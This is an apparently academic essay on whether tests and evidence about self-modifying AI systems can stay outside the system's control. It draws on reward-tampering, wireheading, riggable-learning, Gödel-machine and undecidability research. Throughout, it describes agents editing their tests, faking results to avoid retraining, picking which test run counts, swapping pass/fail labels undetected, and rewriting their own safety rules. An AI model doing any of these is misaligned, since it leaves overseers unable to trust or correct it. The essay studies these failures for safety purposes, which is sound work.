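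One way to test a checkpoint that should be able to stop an action is to ask whether the party it restrains can, by itself, alter the rule, supply everything the rule requires, disable the checkpoint, or go round it. The same tests work for a channel of evidence. A coding agent might alter its test suite by editing the tests, or supply everything the suite requires by writing both the program and the expected answers. It might disable the suite by stopping it from running while an old pass stays on display, or go round it by releasing code through an emergency route that skips the suite.

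A hardware security module, a device that holds signing keys, can be separate from its client, tamper-resistant and necessary for every signature, yet provide no check on the client. This happens when the device signs whenever it receives the right credentials and approvals, and the client controls all of them. The device does restrain the client if it also requires a condition that only the device's own operators can supply, although the same two parties have to take part in both cases.

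The principle covers authority as well as ability for two reasons. Permission usually brings ability with it, since a company that lets an agent maintain the tests will give it the means to change them. A system with permission can also weaken its own tests without breaking any rule, so an auditor looking for violations would find none, while withholding permission makes every such edit a violation.

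But a company cannot rely on the prohibition alone, because it is also trying to find out whether the system obeys.

### Corrupted rewards

The earliest exact versions of these ideas come from research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Designers intend the reward to measure how well the agent is doing, but the agent is trained to maximize it.

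Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, separate the true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ that an agent earns in a state $s$ from the reward $\hat{R}(s)$ that it observes. A corruption function $C$ connects them:

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In the shower, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1, while in most other rooms it changes nothing. The subscript shows that the corruption depends on the state. Because the robot chooses which state to be in, it can affect how its reward is corrupted. The formula is the same whether the robot enters the shower by accident or hijacks the sensor on purpose.

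An agent that knows nothing about how its reward is corrupted provably cannot learn to overcome the corruption. Any world with true reward $\dot{R}$ has a mirror world whose true reward is $1 - \dot{R}$ and whose corruption function makes the observed rewards identical. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, but the states worth visiting in one are those to avoid in the other. As a result, any strategy's worst-case shortfall, compared with an agent that knows the truth, is at least half that of the worst strategy. A robot that receives a corrupt reward in the shower could bake cakes instead, but for all it can tell, the cake reward may be the corrupt one.

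A company that had only the robot's reward log would face the same ambiguity. It could not interpret the readings, no matter how many it collected, without some knowledge of the mechanism from another source.

Knowing that only a few states are corrupt is not enough either. Everitt and colleagues found cases where an agent does almost as badly as possible even though it pursues true reward and treats the reading only as evidence of it. The agent sees a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check a corrupt state's high reading against.

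One remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about one state while in another. Suppose there are two states, at most one is corrupt, and the observed rewards are 0 for the first and 1 for the second. An ordinary agent can rule out only one of the four possible combinations of true rewards. An agent with decoupled feedback can observe both rewards from both states. If the observations agree, it can be sure they are correct, because any error would require both states to be corrupt.

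If at most $q$ states are corrupt, an agent can learn the true reward of a state by observing that reward from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. With $q = 3$, seven states are enough, because at least four of the observations must be correct. The earlier case of ten tests is less favourable because one break-in could corrupt them all. Agreement among many channels is convincing if someone already knows how many of them the system could have corrupted, and no one can learn that number from the channels.

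### Tampering with a reward function or with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) draws the causal paths by which an agent can raise its reward. The legitimate path runs from action to state to reward. One unwanted path runs through the implemented reward function, which is usually a program on a nearby computer, and another runs through the information that this program receives.

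They illustrate both in a small grid world where the designers want the agent to bring diamonds, and not rocks, to a goal area. In one version, two tiles control whether rocks and diamonds count for or against the agent. An agent that maximises its observed reward steps on the tiles until both count in its favour, then collects both. In another version, the reward program stays unchanged, but the agent can add fake diamonds to the program's input, like taping pictures to a camera lens. The agent fills that input with fakes and walks to the goal area.

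Tampering with the function violates condition 1. Tampering with the inputs usually does too, if the camera counts as part of the mechanism, and otherwise violates condition 2. Either violation disqualifies the channel, so it makes little difference how an engineer classifies the camera.

Everitt and colleagues treat gaming as a separate problem. An agent games a reward when it finds a state that an intact, correctly informed reward function scores too highly. In a well-known example that they and others have used, a boat-racing agent scored points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while it lost every race. The agent changed no part of the scoring. But if the fact is how well the boat races, the score was not external, because it rose without that fact changing. The two causal conditions therefore require more than preventing tampering. Even if a company locks down every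 component of a test, the agent may still be able to change the reading by exploiting a gap in what the test measures.

A causal diagram can establish that a channel is external, provided it includes every real path, but it cannot show that a system will use a path that exists. If no directed path runs from the agent's actions to the reward function, the actions cannot affect it. If there is a path, the actions may or may not affect it, depending on details the diagram leaves out.

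The remedies in the same work target the agent's motives. In one, the agent judges its plans by its current reward function, so it has no reason to change the future one, although its actions could still do so. This remedy could make a system safer, but it does not make the channel external. To rely on it, a company would need evidence from some other channel that the agent has the intended design.

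### Rigging and influencing what a system learns

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines agents that have to learn their goal while they act. It asks when such an agent can steer what it learns, and defines two degrees of protection.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent cannot change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $h$ a complete history of its actions and observations, and $e(h)$ the average of the reward functions that the process considers possible after $h$. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards,

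$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every policy. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment $\mu$, so that the agent's history merely provides evidence about which environment it is in:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The running example is a child who asks only one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and follows the advice. Success comes more easily in banking. Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what each parent would answer.

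| What the parents would answer | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, with an even chance of "banker" or "doctor" | No | No |
| Each answers "banker" or "doctor" independently, with even chances | No | Yes |
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

If the child knows which career each parent would name, and the two differ, it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. If each parent's answer instead depends on an independent coin toss, the child cannot raise the chance of hearing "banker", so the process is unriggable. But the choice of parent still determines the result whenever the two would disagree.

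That leftover influence can be serious. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss will decide which color it plays, and it will earn a reward if that color wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two rewards, so that it earns a reward if its opponent wins. The chance of each reward function remains one half, so the process is still unriggable. The agent swaps them anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

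The same manipulation could affect a test of AI systems. Suppose half of all versions are safe, and a system swaps the labels "pass" and "fail". Every unsafe version then passes and every safe one fails, but the pass rate stays at 50 per cent. A company that checks for tampering by tracking its pass rate would not detect the swap.

They also ran these agents in a simple grid world. When both parents would say "doctor", an agent with a riggable process avoided them and walked to the banker's money. It counted this as a reward of 4.9, but it earned −0.1 under the correct reward function. Another agent always used the answer the mother would have given, whatever it did itself. It went to the doctor's stethoscope and earned 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent with the influenceable process asked the nearer parent and averaged 2.45 under the correct reward function, while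 the protected agent averaged 5.0.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse holds only in part. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average results, if the set of possible environments is large enough.

The mechanism of a channel of evidence, including the standard for a pass, should be uninfluenceable, but that requirement can be too strict for the fact to be learned. In a safety test, that fact is the system's own conduct, which the system necessarily affects. In the career example, the fact is about the parents, so the child should have no effect on it.

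Their envelope thought experiment shows how a standard can meet that requirement. An agent told to maximise the reward described in a note that someone put in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write a note, but doing so gives it no information about its goal. A company could likewise fix its acceptance criteria before a version exists, or ask what criteria reviewers would have set if they had never seen that version's arguments. Fixing the criteria early is far easier to carry out.

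Keeping a channel external also makes mistakes harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can affect what those humans do. Letting a company's staff repair a faulty test halfway through a trial therefore gives the system a way to influence the test through them, but if they can't repair it, the company may have to live with the fault.

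### Accuracy, secrecy and statistical independence

An external channel may be inaccurate. If a company approved each version of the system by tossing a coin, the system could not affect the result, but the result would be worthless as evidence. Conversely, an honest system's report on itself may be perfectly accurate even though the system controls it entirely. Externality concerns only who can influence the reading, so a company must establish separately how accurate the reading is.

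A channel can be inaccurate and still be external if its error does not depend on the system's choices, as with a scale that always shows two kilograms too much. If the error depends on something the system chooses, the system can influence the reading. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* gives the example of an automatic check for whether a robot has grasped an object, which can miss what its sensors do not detect. Training on that check can reinforce faulty grasps, which the robot then carries out on real hardware. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because repeated updates favour whatever movements the check scores well, including those it scores wrongly.

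Secrecy is also distinct from externality. The rules of chess are public, but a player who knows them still has to play well to win. An agent that unknowingly writes to a hidden log still determines what it writes there. Secrecy helps when a test samples only part of the fact being tested, as with the 200 test inputs. To pass reliably without knowing which inputs the suite uses, an agent has to write code that works on most inputs. Hiding the inputs protects the channel only as long as they stay hidden, whereas a complete test of the fact would not need to be hidden.

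Statistical independence is the property people most easily confuse with externality. A useful channel's readings must correlate with the system's conduct, so complete independence is undesirable. A company wants the channel's errors to be unrelated to the system's errors.

A judge might use its own answer key to mark a system's answers to 100 true-or-false questions. The key is wrong on ten questions, and the system also gets ten wrong. Each question has only one right answer and one wrong one, so the system can change its mark on a question only by changing whether it is right. The judge is therefore external on each question taken separately. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the system should score about 82, because it agrees with the key on about 81 questions where both are right and one where both are wrong. If both learned the same ten errors from the same data, the system scores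 100, although it got only 90 right.

In that example, the same training data shaped both the system and the judge. Neither influenced the other, and nobody manipulated anything. The score would stay at 100 even if the company froze the judge, moved it to another building or revoked the system's permissions. The company would need a judge with different training, or a check that does not rely on learned opinions.

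If the system found out where the key is wrong, it could use the shared errors to control its score. It could choose which ten questions to miss and so get any even score from 80 to 100 with exactly 90 right answers. The judge would then no longer be external with respect to how many questions the system answers correctly, even though its weights and key are unchanged and the only difference is what the system knows.

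### Five powers over evidence

A system may control some stages of a channel but not others. Wu and colleagues distinguish five powers over the account of an operation. These powers apply to the coding agent and its activity log as follows.

| Power | What the agent could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Produce | Write the log entries | Entries may be false from the start |
| Attest | Certify that the log is complete | Readers may accept entries that nobody checked |
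| Preserve | Run the storage that keeps the log | The log lasts only as long as the agent keeps it |
| Suppress | Delete or withhold entries | The remaining entries may be true but misleading |
| Officially designate | Decide which of several records counts | An accurate record may exist and have no effect |

Designation is easy to overlook because it leaves every individual record intact. Suppose an unsafe version has a 10 per cent chance of passing a randomised test on any one run, and the agent may run the test ten times and submit one result as official. The agent cannot control the outcome of any single run, but the chance that at least one run passes is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent. Because the agent chooses which result to submit, the result that reaches the company is not external, even though the test is.

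Wu and colleagues give an example in which one party can release software to the public by itself. In one arrangement, outsiders preserve conflicting accounts and decide which record is official. In another, which they call evidence-control collapse, the releasing party does both and can also suppress the conflicting accounts. The party's power to release software is the same in both arrangements, so a company can lose control of its evidence with no visible change in how work gets done.

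The definition of collapse is narrower than the principle requires. It applies only if a conflicting account could exist, and if the party in charge can suppress all such accounts and alone decide which record counts. If a system is the only possible source of information about itself, there can be no conflicting account to suppress, so the definition does not apply. Under the principle, however, this is the worst case, because there is no external channel.

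Under this principle, the agent can write, sign and store its own log without doing harm, as long as another record exists over which it has none of the five powers. Something outside the agent's control must produce that other record, which is usually the hardest part to arrange. If only the agent could write a record, outside storage and outside auditors cannot make up for that.

### Relative to which actions

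Whether a channel is external depends on which actions the system can take, and all of the formal definitions include this dependence. Armstrong and colleagues compare results across a stated set of policies. Wu and colleagues tie every finding to a stated list of powers and warn that an omitted debugging interface or recovery route could change the finding. A channel that is external for one set of actions is also external for any smaller set, but adding even one action can make it no longer external.

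In some versions of *Super Mario*, a bug lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain sequences of moves inside the game. Everitt and colleagues point out that a capable agent could use this bug to set the score directly. The score is not external to an agent that can find and execute such a sequence, even though the buttons are unchanged. A designer who thinks of the controls as buttons for running and jumping would leave this action off the list and mistake the score for external.

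A system's actions also include what it can get others to do. An agent that cannot edit a test suite may be able to persuade an engineer to edit it, instruct another agent that has access, or leave a note for its successor. Each is a path from the agent's choices to the mechanism. A company that lists only direct commands will wrongly count some channels as external.

This requires deciding where the system ends. Ohmura and colleagues hold that a system can be open to outside influence and still have a boundary. They count a mechanism as part of a system when everything that makes it up lies within the system's own loops of cause and composition. An outside cause acts on the system without belonging to any such loop. Suppose a company retrains its judge every month on the coding agent's latest outputs and trains the agent on the judge's verdicts, so that each shapes the other in a loop. On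 this criterion, a judge made up entirely of what it learned in that loop is part of the self-modifying system, even if it runs on separate hardware under another team's name.

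## Why the check cannot come from inside the system

There are three main arguments that no fully self-modifying system can guarantee that its own tests, including such a judge, will stay reliable, even if a company lets it rewrite everything else on that condition. Perrier argues that every modification depends on something it leaves unchanged. Results from the theory of computation show that no automatic test can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Philosophers have shown that a source of evidence can indicate that it is reliable whether or not it is. This last argument supports an outside check most directly.

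### What the Gödel machine keeps fixed

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of the program deals with the outside world. Another part, the proof searcher, looks for a rewriting program together with a proof that

$$u(\text{rewrite at time } t) > u(\text{keep searching at time } t)$$

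Here $u$ is usually the total reward the machine expects over the rest of its life. A proven rewrite is better than continuing to search, even counting the option of making any better rewrite found later. The proof also covers every later rewrite that this one affects. Schmidhuber therefore holds that the machine needs no second evaluator to check the first. The machine may even change its utility function if it can prove that the new one is better by the old one's standard.

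The machine cannot rewrite the hardwired rule that takes it from each state to the next. It also cannot alter the clock or the store for incoming signals, including rewards, because the hardware reserves them. The proof of optimality assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot confirm for itself because a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

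These fixed parts protect the record of rewards, but they don't ensure that the rewards measure anything useful. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments the machine would earn the most reward by repeating one pleasurable action as fast as possible, and that it might delete its proof searcher to save time. He also suggests that a machine with a 100-year life might spend ten years building itself faster hardware. So although the software can't rewrite the hardware, the machine may still be able to replace it by acting on the world.

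*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) cites Steunebrink and Schmidhuber's observation that the designers of a real Gödel machine must either let evaluators check one another in an endless loop or fix one of them by decree. The loop never reaches a final check, while a decree provides one that is final because of the designers' decision rather than a proof by the machine.

### Perrier's theorem

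Perrier uses the word "supplement", borrowed from the philosopher Jacques Derrida, for anything a modification depends on and leaves unchanged. In Perrier's model, three operators act on the system's possible states. The update $U$ changes the system, $D$ applies the tests that distinguish its features, and $R$ produces its description of itself. The commutator $[U,D] = UD - DU$ is zero if the order of updating and testing makes no difference. A supplement is anything that commutes with $U$.

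The theorem applies when the system builds its self-description from its tests, using only sums, products and supplements. Then

$$[U,R] = \sum_j A_j\,[U,D]\,B_j$$

for some operators $A_j$ and $B_j$. If an update disturbs the tests, every term on the right contains that disturbance. The self-description inherits it unless the terms happen to cancel. A system that describes itself and then updates will usually end up with a different description from one that updates first.

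A system with two states shows both the result and its exception. Suppose $D$ is $+1$ for "pass" and $-1$ for "fail", and an update swaps the two states. A self-description that records $D$ does not survive the update, but one that records only $D^2$ does, because $D^2$ is 1 in either state. That description reveals only that the system took a test. Everything that commutes with this update treats the two states alike, so the update has supplements, but none of them can tell a pass from a fail.

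Supplements are easy to find because, as Perrier notes, every update commutes with the operation that does nothing and with any polynomial in the update itself. The theorem therefore shows only that a self-description built from tests may stop being valid when the system changes the tests. It does not show that a self-modifying system lacks a fixed reference or needs an external one.

The informal argument has a separate gap. Perrier says that the part doing the modifying must stay unmodified at least while the change lasts. That gives each change something fixed, but it need not be the same thing every time. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe how a program can replace even its kernel, the code that carries out its modifications:

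1. The program stores the new kernel as inactive data.
2. It changes a pointer so that its next version starts from the new kernel.
3. The new kernel overwrites the old one.

The program never rewrites the code it is running, yet none of the original kernel remains after all three steps. Only the machinery that runs whatever program it receives lasts throughout. Such machinery ordinarily runs harmful and safe programs alike, unless its designers have built in a check.

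### No hard rules inside a rewritable program

Zhang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about safety rules. They study programs that contain a description of their own code, simulate themselves for a limited number of steps, evaluate the result and output a modified successor. They prove that a chain of such successors can reach any program, and that for each region of the original program, there is a chain that rewrites it.

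The corollary "No internal hard invariants" applies this to a region of code that holds a safety rule. Some chain of modifications can rewrite that region. An evaluator inside the program can forbid the change, but some chain can rewrite the evaluator too. A permanent rule therefore needs an enforcement boundary that the program cannot write to.

The proof shows only what is reachable, because it uses an evaluator that accepts everything and an editing procedure that runs through all possible texts. A real system with a strict evaluator might never take any of these paths. A Gödel machine, for example, keeps its utility function unless it can prove that a change is better by the old standard. Zhang and colleagues accept that an evaluator limits which changes a system makes, but they argue that this protection lasts only as long as the evaluator does. If the evaluator wrongly approves a change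 to itself, it may no longer be there to reject later ones.

The corollary's conclusion that the boundary must lie outside the program is close to a tautology. "Outside" here means "where the program cannot write", so the conclusion is only that a rule the program cannot rewrite must be stored where the program cannot write. A safety rule on an unwritable chip in the agent's own computer meets that condition, so the corollary doesn't establish that the rule must be kept in another building or by another organisation.

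Zhang and colleagues switch between these meanings. Their corollary allows the boundary to be an external runtime, hardware or an institution, but in their discussion they call human and institutional oversight the only boundary available at present. Their proof gives no reason to rule out an external runtime or hardware.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives a further reason to distrust the labels. It proves that engineers can move a check from the harness to the final verifier without changing which tasks the whole arrangement accepts. Both components change, but the results stay the same. The move can still matter a great deal for a self-modifying system, because an agent that can write to the harness but not to the verifier can remove the check only while it is in the harness. An auditor should therefore ask who can change the check, whichever component holds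 it.

A corollary is that if a company lets a system rewrite all of its code, the company cannot count on any rule in that code to be permanent. Zhang and colleagues apply this to the "three laws" that Fang and colleagues proposed for self-evolving agents, and think the laws can bind an agent only if the harness enforces them. The corollary does not show that a suitable boundary exists, or that whatever is behind it will be a good test.

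### A limit on every automatic gate

Even if a company protects its gate from modification, the gate can still make mistakes, and a mathematical result shows that some of them are unavoidable. *The Self-Improvement Problem* sets two conditions for a gate. It must be sound, meaning it never accepts a candidate that fails to improve on the current program, and complete, meaning it never rejects one that does. No automatic gate that always reaches a decision can meet both conditions if it has to judge every possible program.

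The proof uses a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. Let the current program $p$ score 0, and let $V(p,q)$ be 1 if the gate accepts candidate $q$ and 0 if it rejects it. Now take a candidate that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

$$q(0) = 1 - V(p,q)$$

If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is an improvement. The gate is wrong either way. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code as $q$ does.

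The argument assumes that the gate is a computable procedure that always gives an answer. It also assumes that candidates can be any programs, with no limit on how long they run, and that the measure of quality depends only on what a program does and differs between at least two programs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* describes the theorem as close to a restatement of Rice's 1953 theorem that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. The paper adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate and a proof that an easier task is also impossible, namely finding just one improvement in any list that contains one, even with access to the code that generates the list.

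Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A gate that rejects every change is sound, and one that accepts every change is complete. The Gödel machine, a more useful design, accepts a change only with a valid proof that it is an improvement. If the machine's proof system is sound, it never accepts a bad change, but it must miss infinitely many good ones. Schmidhuber acknowledged that his machine would have to ignore improvements it could not prove.

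Several changes to the gate seem to offer a way out, but most do not.

| Change to the gate | Does the limit still apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It uses random choices and errs at most one time in three | Yes | An ordinary program could simulate all the choices and take the likelier verdict |
| Its code is secret | Yes | A candidate that defeats it still exists, though it is harder to find |
| It remembers earlier cases | Yes | For each state of its memory, some candidate defeats it |
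| It runs on separate hardware | Yes | The proof does not depend on where the gate runs |
| It tests a limited number of candidates for a limited time | No, if the score also counts only that time | It can simulate every candidate up to the limit |
| It consults a person | The theorem does not apply | The theorem covers only computable procedures |

The last row does not show that people avoid these mistakes. It only means that the theorem says nothing about them.

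### Where guarantees return

Real gates have deadlines. *The Self-Improvement Problem* considers a score that counts only what a program does within $T$ steps, with a fixed number of candidates and a time limit for generating each one. A gate can then simulate every candidate in turn, accept only those that improve this limited score, and find one whenever the list contains one. The contrary candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate, which takes more than $T$ steps. Schmidhuber similarly argued in 2003 that the infinite domains of Rice's theorem hardly matter to a machine that will meet a limited number of events in its lifetime.

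A guarantee about the limited score does not extend to the true score. A program might get all 20 tasks right but be too slow to finish any within the time limit, so its limited score is 0 and its true score is 20. An update then makes it fast on one task and wrong on another. The limited score rises to 1, the gate accepts the update, and the true score falls to 19. After ten such updates, the program is fast on ten tasks and wrong on the other ten, so its limited score has risen to 10 and its true score has fallen to 10.

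The gate applies its own standard correctly throughout the example, and nothing tries to deceive it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* recommends an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. It is still not known how fast such losses could grow if the system adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

### Why this does not favour an outside gate

The impossibility proof applies to any automatic gate, including a locked test server run by another company as well as a test inside the agent. Undecidability alone therefore doesn't justify preferring external checks.

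Zhang and colleagues prove their own version of the undecidability result for a system that judges its successors, and remark that external selection avoids the problem. It does so only in a limited sense. An outside judge can observe how a successor performs instead of predicting it, but those observations cover only what the successor has done so far. If the judge has to decide whether the successor will be better in general, it faces the same undecidable question as the system.

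Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the limit to outside supervisors. He argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI system must itself be a general AI system, which needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. He allows that an algorithm can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, but claims that no algorithm can extend that verification to whatever the system becomes next unless what the system computes has stopped changing.

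The regress depends on how much the supervisor has to do. A supervisor that had to settle every question about a general system might well need to be just as general, but one that only checks proofs can be simple. Schmidhuber's machine builds its proofs using only six instructions, none of which can insert a false step, so checking a proof is trivial, however hard it was to find. A small fixed checker can therefore supervise a much more capable system, as long as the company accepts that the checker will reject many good updates. Gumbau Mezquita himself lists proof-carrying code among the practical compromises.

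Protecting the gate from modification prevents the system from making it less accurate. Even an outside gate is wrong about some candidates, and the system may discover which ones. If the gate is inside the system, the system can also change it to be wrong about more candidates, until it accepts everything. Both gates are imperfect, so the computability result does not distinguish between them. A company choosing between them should consider how often each is wrong and whether the system can make it worse.

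### A gauge that vouches for itself

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a case of self-vouching in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). A driver named Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge but has never checked whether it works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full. From this she infers that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

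Each step looks acceptable, but the conclusion does not, because Roxanne never compared the gauge with anything except itself. A gauge stuck on "full" would have given her the same perfect record. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel used it against reliabilism, the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge is reliable, reliabilism seems to imply that Roxanne can learn this without really checking it.

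A self-modifying system can likewise use its own evaluator to check that evaluator. Suppose an internal judge has approved 500 updates, and the company asks whether those approvals were correct. The system runs the judge on the same updates again and reports that every one was an improvement. A judge that approves everything would produce the same report, so by the earlier argument about likelihood ratios, the report gives the company no evidence about whether the judge is accurate.

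Stewart Cohen argued in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002) that the difficulty affects not only reliabilism but any theory that lets a source provide knowledge before anyone knows that the source is reliable. In one of his examples, someone sees a table that looks red, concludes that it is red, and infers that it is not a white table under red light. The inference is valid, but it seems too easy a way to rule out red lighting. The obvious remedy is to require people to know that a source is reliable before they use it, but they would have to learn that from some source, which would have to meet the same requirement.

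William Alston gave the best-known defence of such reasoning in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). He considered the argument that sense perception is reliable because it has a good record, where the record comes from perception. The argument's conclusion is not one of its premises, so it is not circular in the ordinary logical sense. Alston held that it can justify the conclusion, provided that perception really is reliable and that people may rely on it without first showing this. In *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993), he conceded that the same defence is available to a crystal-ball gazer, who could use the ball's own record to show that it is reliable, provided that it really is.

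Alston's defence may be enough for a system assessing itself. If its judge is reliable, the system may be justified in trusting it. The defence is much less useful to an outside company, which wants to know whether the judge is reliable. An unreliable judge could produce the same argument, and the company would have no way to tell the two judges apart.

In *Epistemic Circularity: Malignant and Benign* (2004), Michael Bergmann holds that circular support can be harmless for someone who has no doubts about a source, but not for someone who doubts it or ought to. A company that tests a system for safety is in the second position, because it has already put the system's reliability in question. Michael Titelbaum's objection to "no-lose" investigations in *Tell Me You Love Me* (2010) also applies here. These investigations can support a claim but could never have counted against it.

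Some internal checks are worth running because they can expose errors. If the judge approves a program and later rejects the same program, at least one verdict is wrong, and the company has learned this without outside help. But passing this check shows only that the judge is consistent, and a judge that approves every program would also pass.

### Does an outside judge escape the circle?

An outside judge can also reason in a circle. A company that defends its test suite by pointing out how often the suite has agreed with its own earlier results reasons just as Roxanne does. But if every source needed independent support, people could not trust anything, including their own eyesight. Some philosophers, such as James Van Cleve, would therefore rather accept easy knowledge than scepticism.

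A company does not need to solve that problem to do better than Roxanne. She could check her fuel gauge against the pump when she fills the tank. If the tank holds 50 litres and the gauge reads a quarter full, the pump should deliver about 37 litres before it stops. The pump may also be faulty, but a stuck gauge usually wouldn't match it, so a match is evidence that both are working.

The pump helps Roxanne check the gauge because its errors are separate from the gauge's. A second sensor inside the tank would work as well if it did not share the gauge's faults. However, a system that can rewrite all of its own code can set the verdicts of two internal judges as easily as one, so the company needs a second source that the system cannot control. This argument supports causal externality more directly than either the need for something unmodified or the limits of computation, and it does not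 require the outside judge to be infallible.

Another argument for internal evidence is that a system might know things about itself that no outsider can observe. Zhang and colleagues review conflicting studies of whether language models have such self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour did. Song and colleagues tested 21 models on their knowledge of language and found no such advantage. Vaugrante and colleagues reported that models with harmful tendencies rated themselves as more harmful, and that these ratings closely tracked the models' behaviour. They also warned that a deceptive model could make such ratings untrustworthy.

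If models have this kind of access, an outside judge could learn something new from their reports. But the researchers assessed the reports' accuracy by comparing them with behaviour they had measured separately. A company could build up a record of such comparisons for its coding agent, but the record would apply only to the version tested. If the agent later rewrites the code that produces its reports, the company has to check them against separately measured behaviour again.

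## What happens when improving systems can shape their own evaluation

A system's own verdicts sometimes disagree with behaviour that a company has measured separately. One explanation is that a reward-seeking agent has increased its reward by changing the observations that determine it. Another is that a selection process that keeps the highest-scoring version has kept one that scored well only because the evaluator made a mistake. This can happen even if no version is optimising for a false result or has any information that an evaluator exists.

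### Agents that gain by changing what they observe

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied an idealised agent with a "delusion box", a device that rewrites observations before they reach the agent. If the environment sends the observation $o$, the agent receives $d(o)$, and the agent chooses the function $d$. At first they assumed that nothing could change the agent's program, which let them study control over inputs in isolation. Whether the agent uses the box depends on what it values.

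| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Yes, because the box can show it the maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly | Yes, because the box can show it that it has reached the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its observations | Yes, because the box's output is easier to predict than the world |
| Knowledge-seeking | Learning about unfamiliar environments | Not consistently, because observations it made up teach it nothing about the world |

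*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) cautions that the formal-looking arguments about the agents that use the box are not complete proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the reinforcement-learning agent uses the box because it would then receive a reward of 1 at every step, while it expects less than 1 on average without it.

Even an agent that doubts such a box exists may find it worth looking for. Suppose it has 10,000 steps left and earns 0.6 per step by doing its task. Looking for the box takes 10 steps, during which it earns nothing. If $p$ is the probability that the box exists, the search pays when

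$$p \times (1 - 0.6) \times 9990 > 0.6 \times 10$$

This holds once $p$ exceeds about 0.15 per cent. The longer the agent expects to run, the smaller the chance that justifies a search.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program as well. Under reasonable assumptions, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves as if its only task were to survive, because the box already gives it the maximum reward and only damage to its program could end that.

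Everitt and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have reached its destination, and the car stops driving. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the extreme case, in which the observed reward stays the same whatever the true reward is, as with the household robot's short-circuited sensor.

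An agent might also change its goal instead of its observations. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), by Everitt and others, examines when it would do so. Suppose an agent values fixing bugs and expects to fix 50 this month. It could rewrite its goal so that every outcome counts as 100, after which it would stop fixing bugs. Its choice depends on how it values the future:

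- A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the goal it will have then. It compares 100 with 50 and rewrites its goal.
- An "ignorant" agent overlooks how the change will affect its later actions. It expects to fix 50 bugs either way, so it may or may not make the change.
- An agent that foresees the effect and judges it by its present goal compares 0 bugs with 50 and leaves the goal alone.

An agent of the last kind has no reason to deceive itself, but it may have a reason to deceive the company. If a bad test result would lead the company to retrain it with a different goal, the agent could protect its current goal by faking the result.

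### Removing the motive but not the ability

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato and colleagues tried to train agents that could tamper with feedback but would gain nothing from it. They showed that standard reinforcement-learning algorithms reward tampering with a user's feedback, even when the user approves or disapproves of the agent's actions instead of rewarding their outcomes.

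In decoupled approval, the agent takes one action but asks the user to rate another, which it draws independently. Suppose the user would rate honest work at 0.6 and tampering at 0, and tampering adds 1 to whatever rating the agent receives.

| What the agent does | Rating if it asks about honest work | Rating if it asks about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0 |
| Tampers | 1.6 | 1 |

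An ordinary agent receives ratings only for what it did. It gets 0.6 for honest work and 1 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, honest work is rated 0.6 higher than tampering in both rows, so the agent learns to work honestly.

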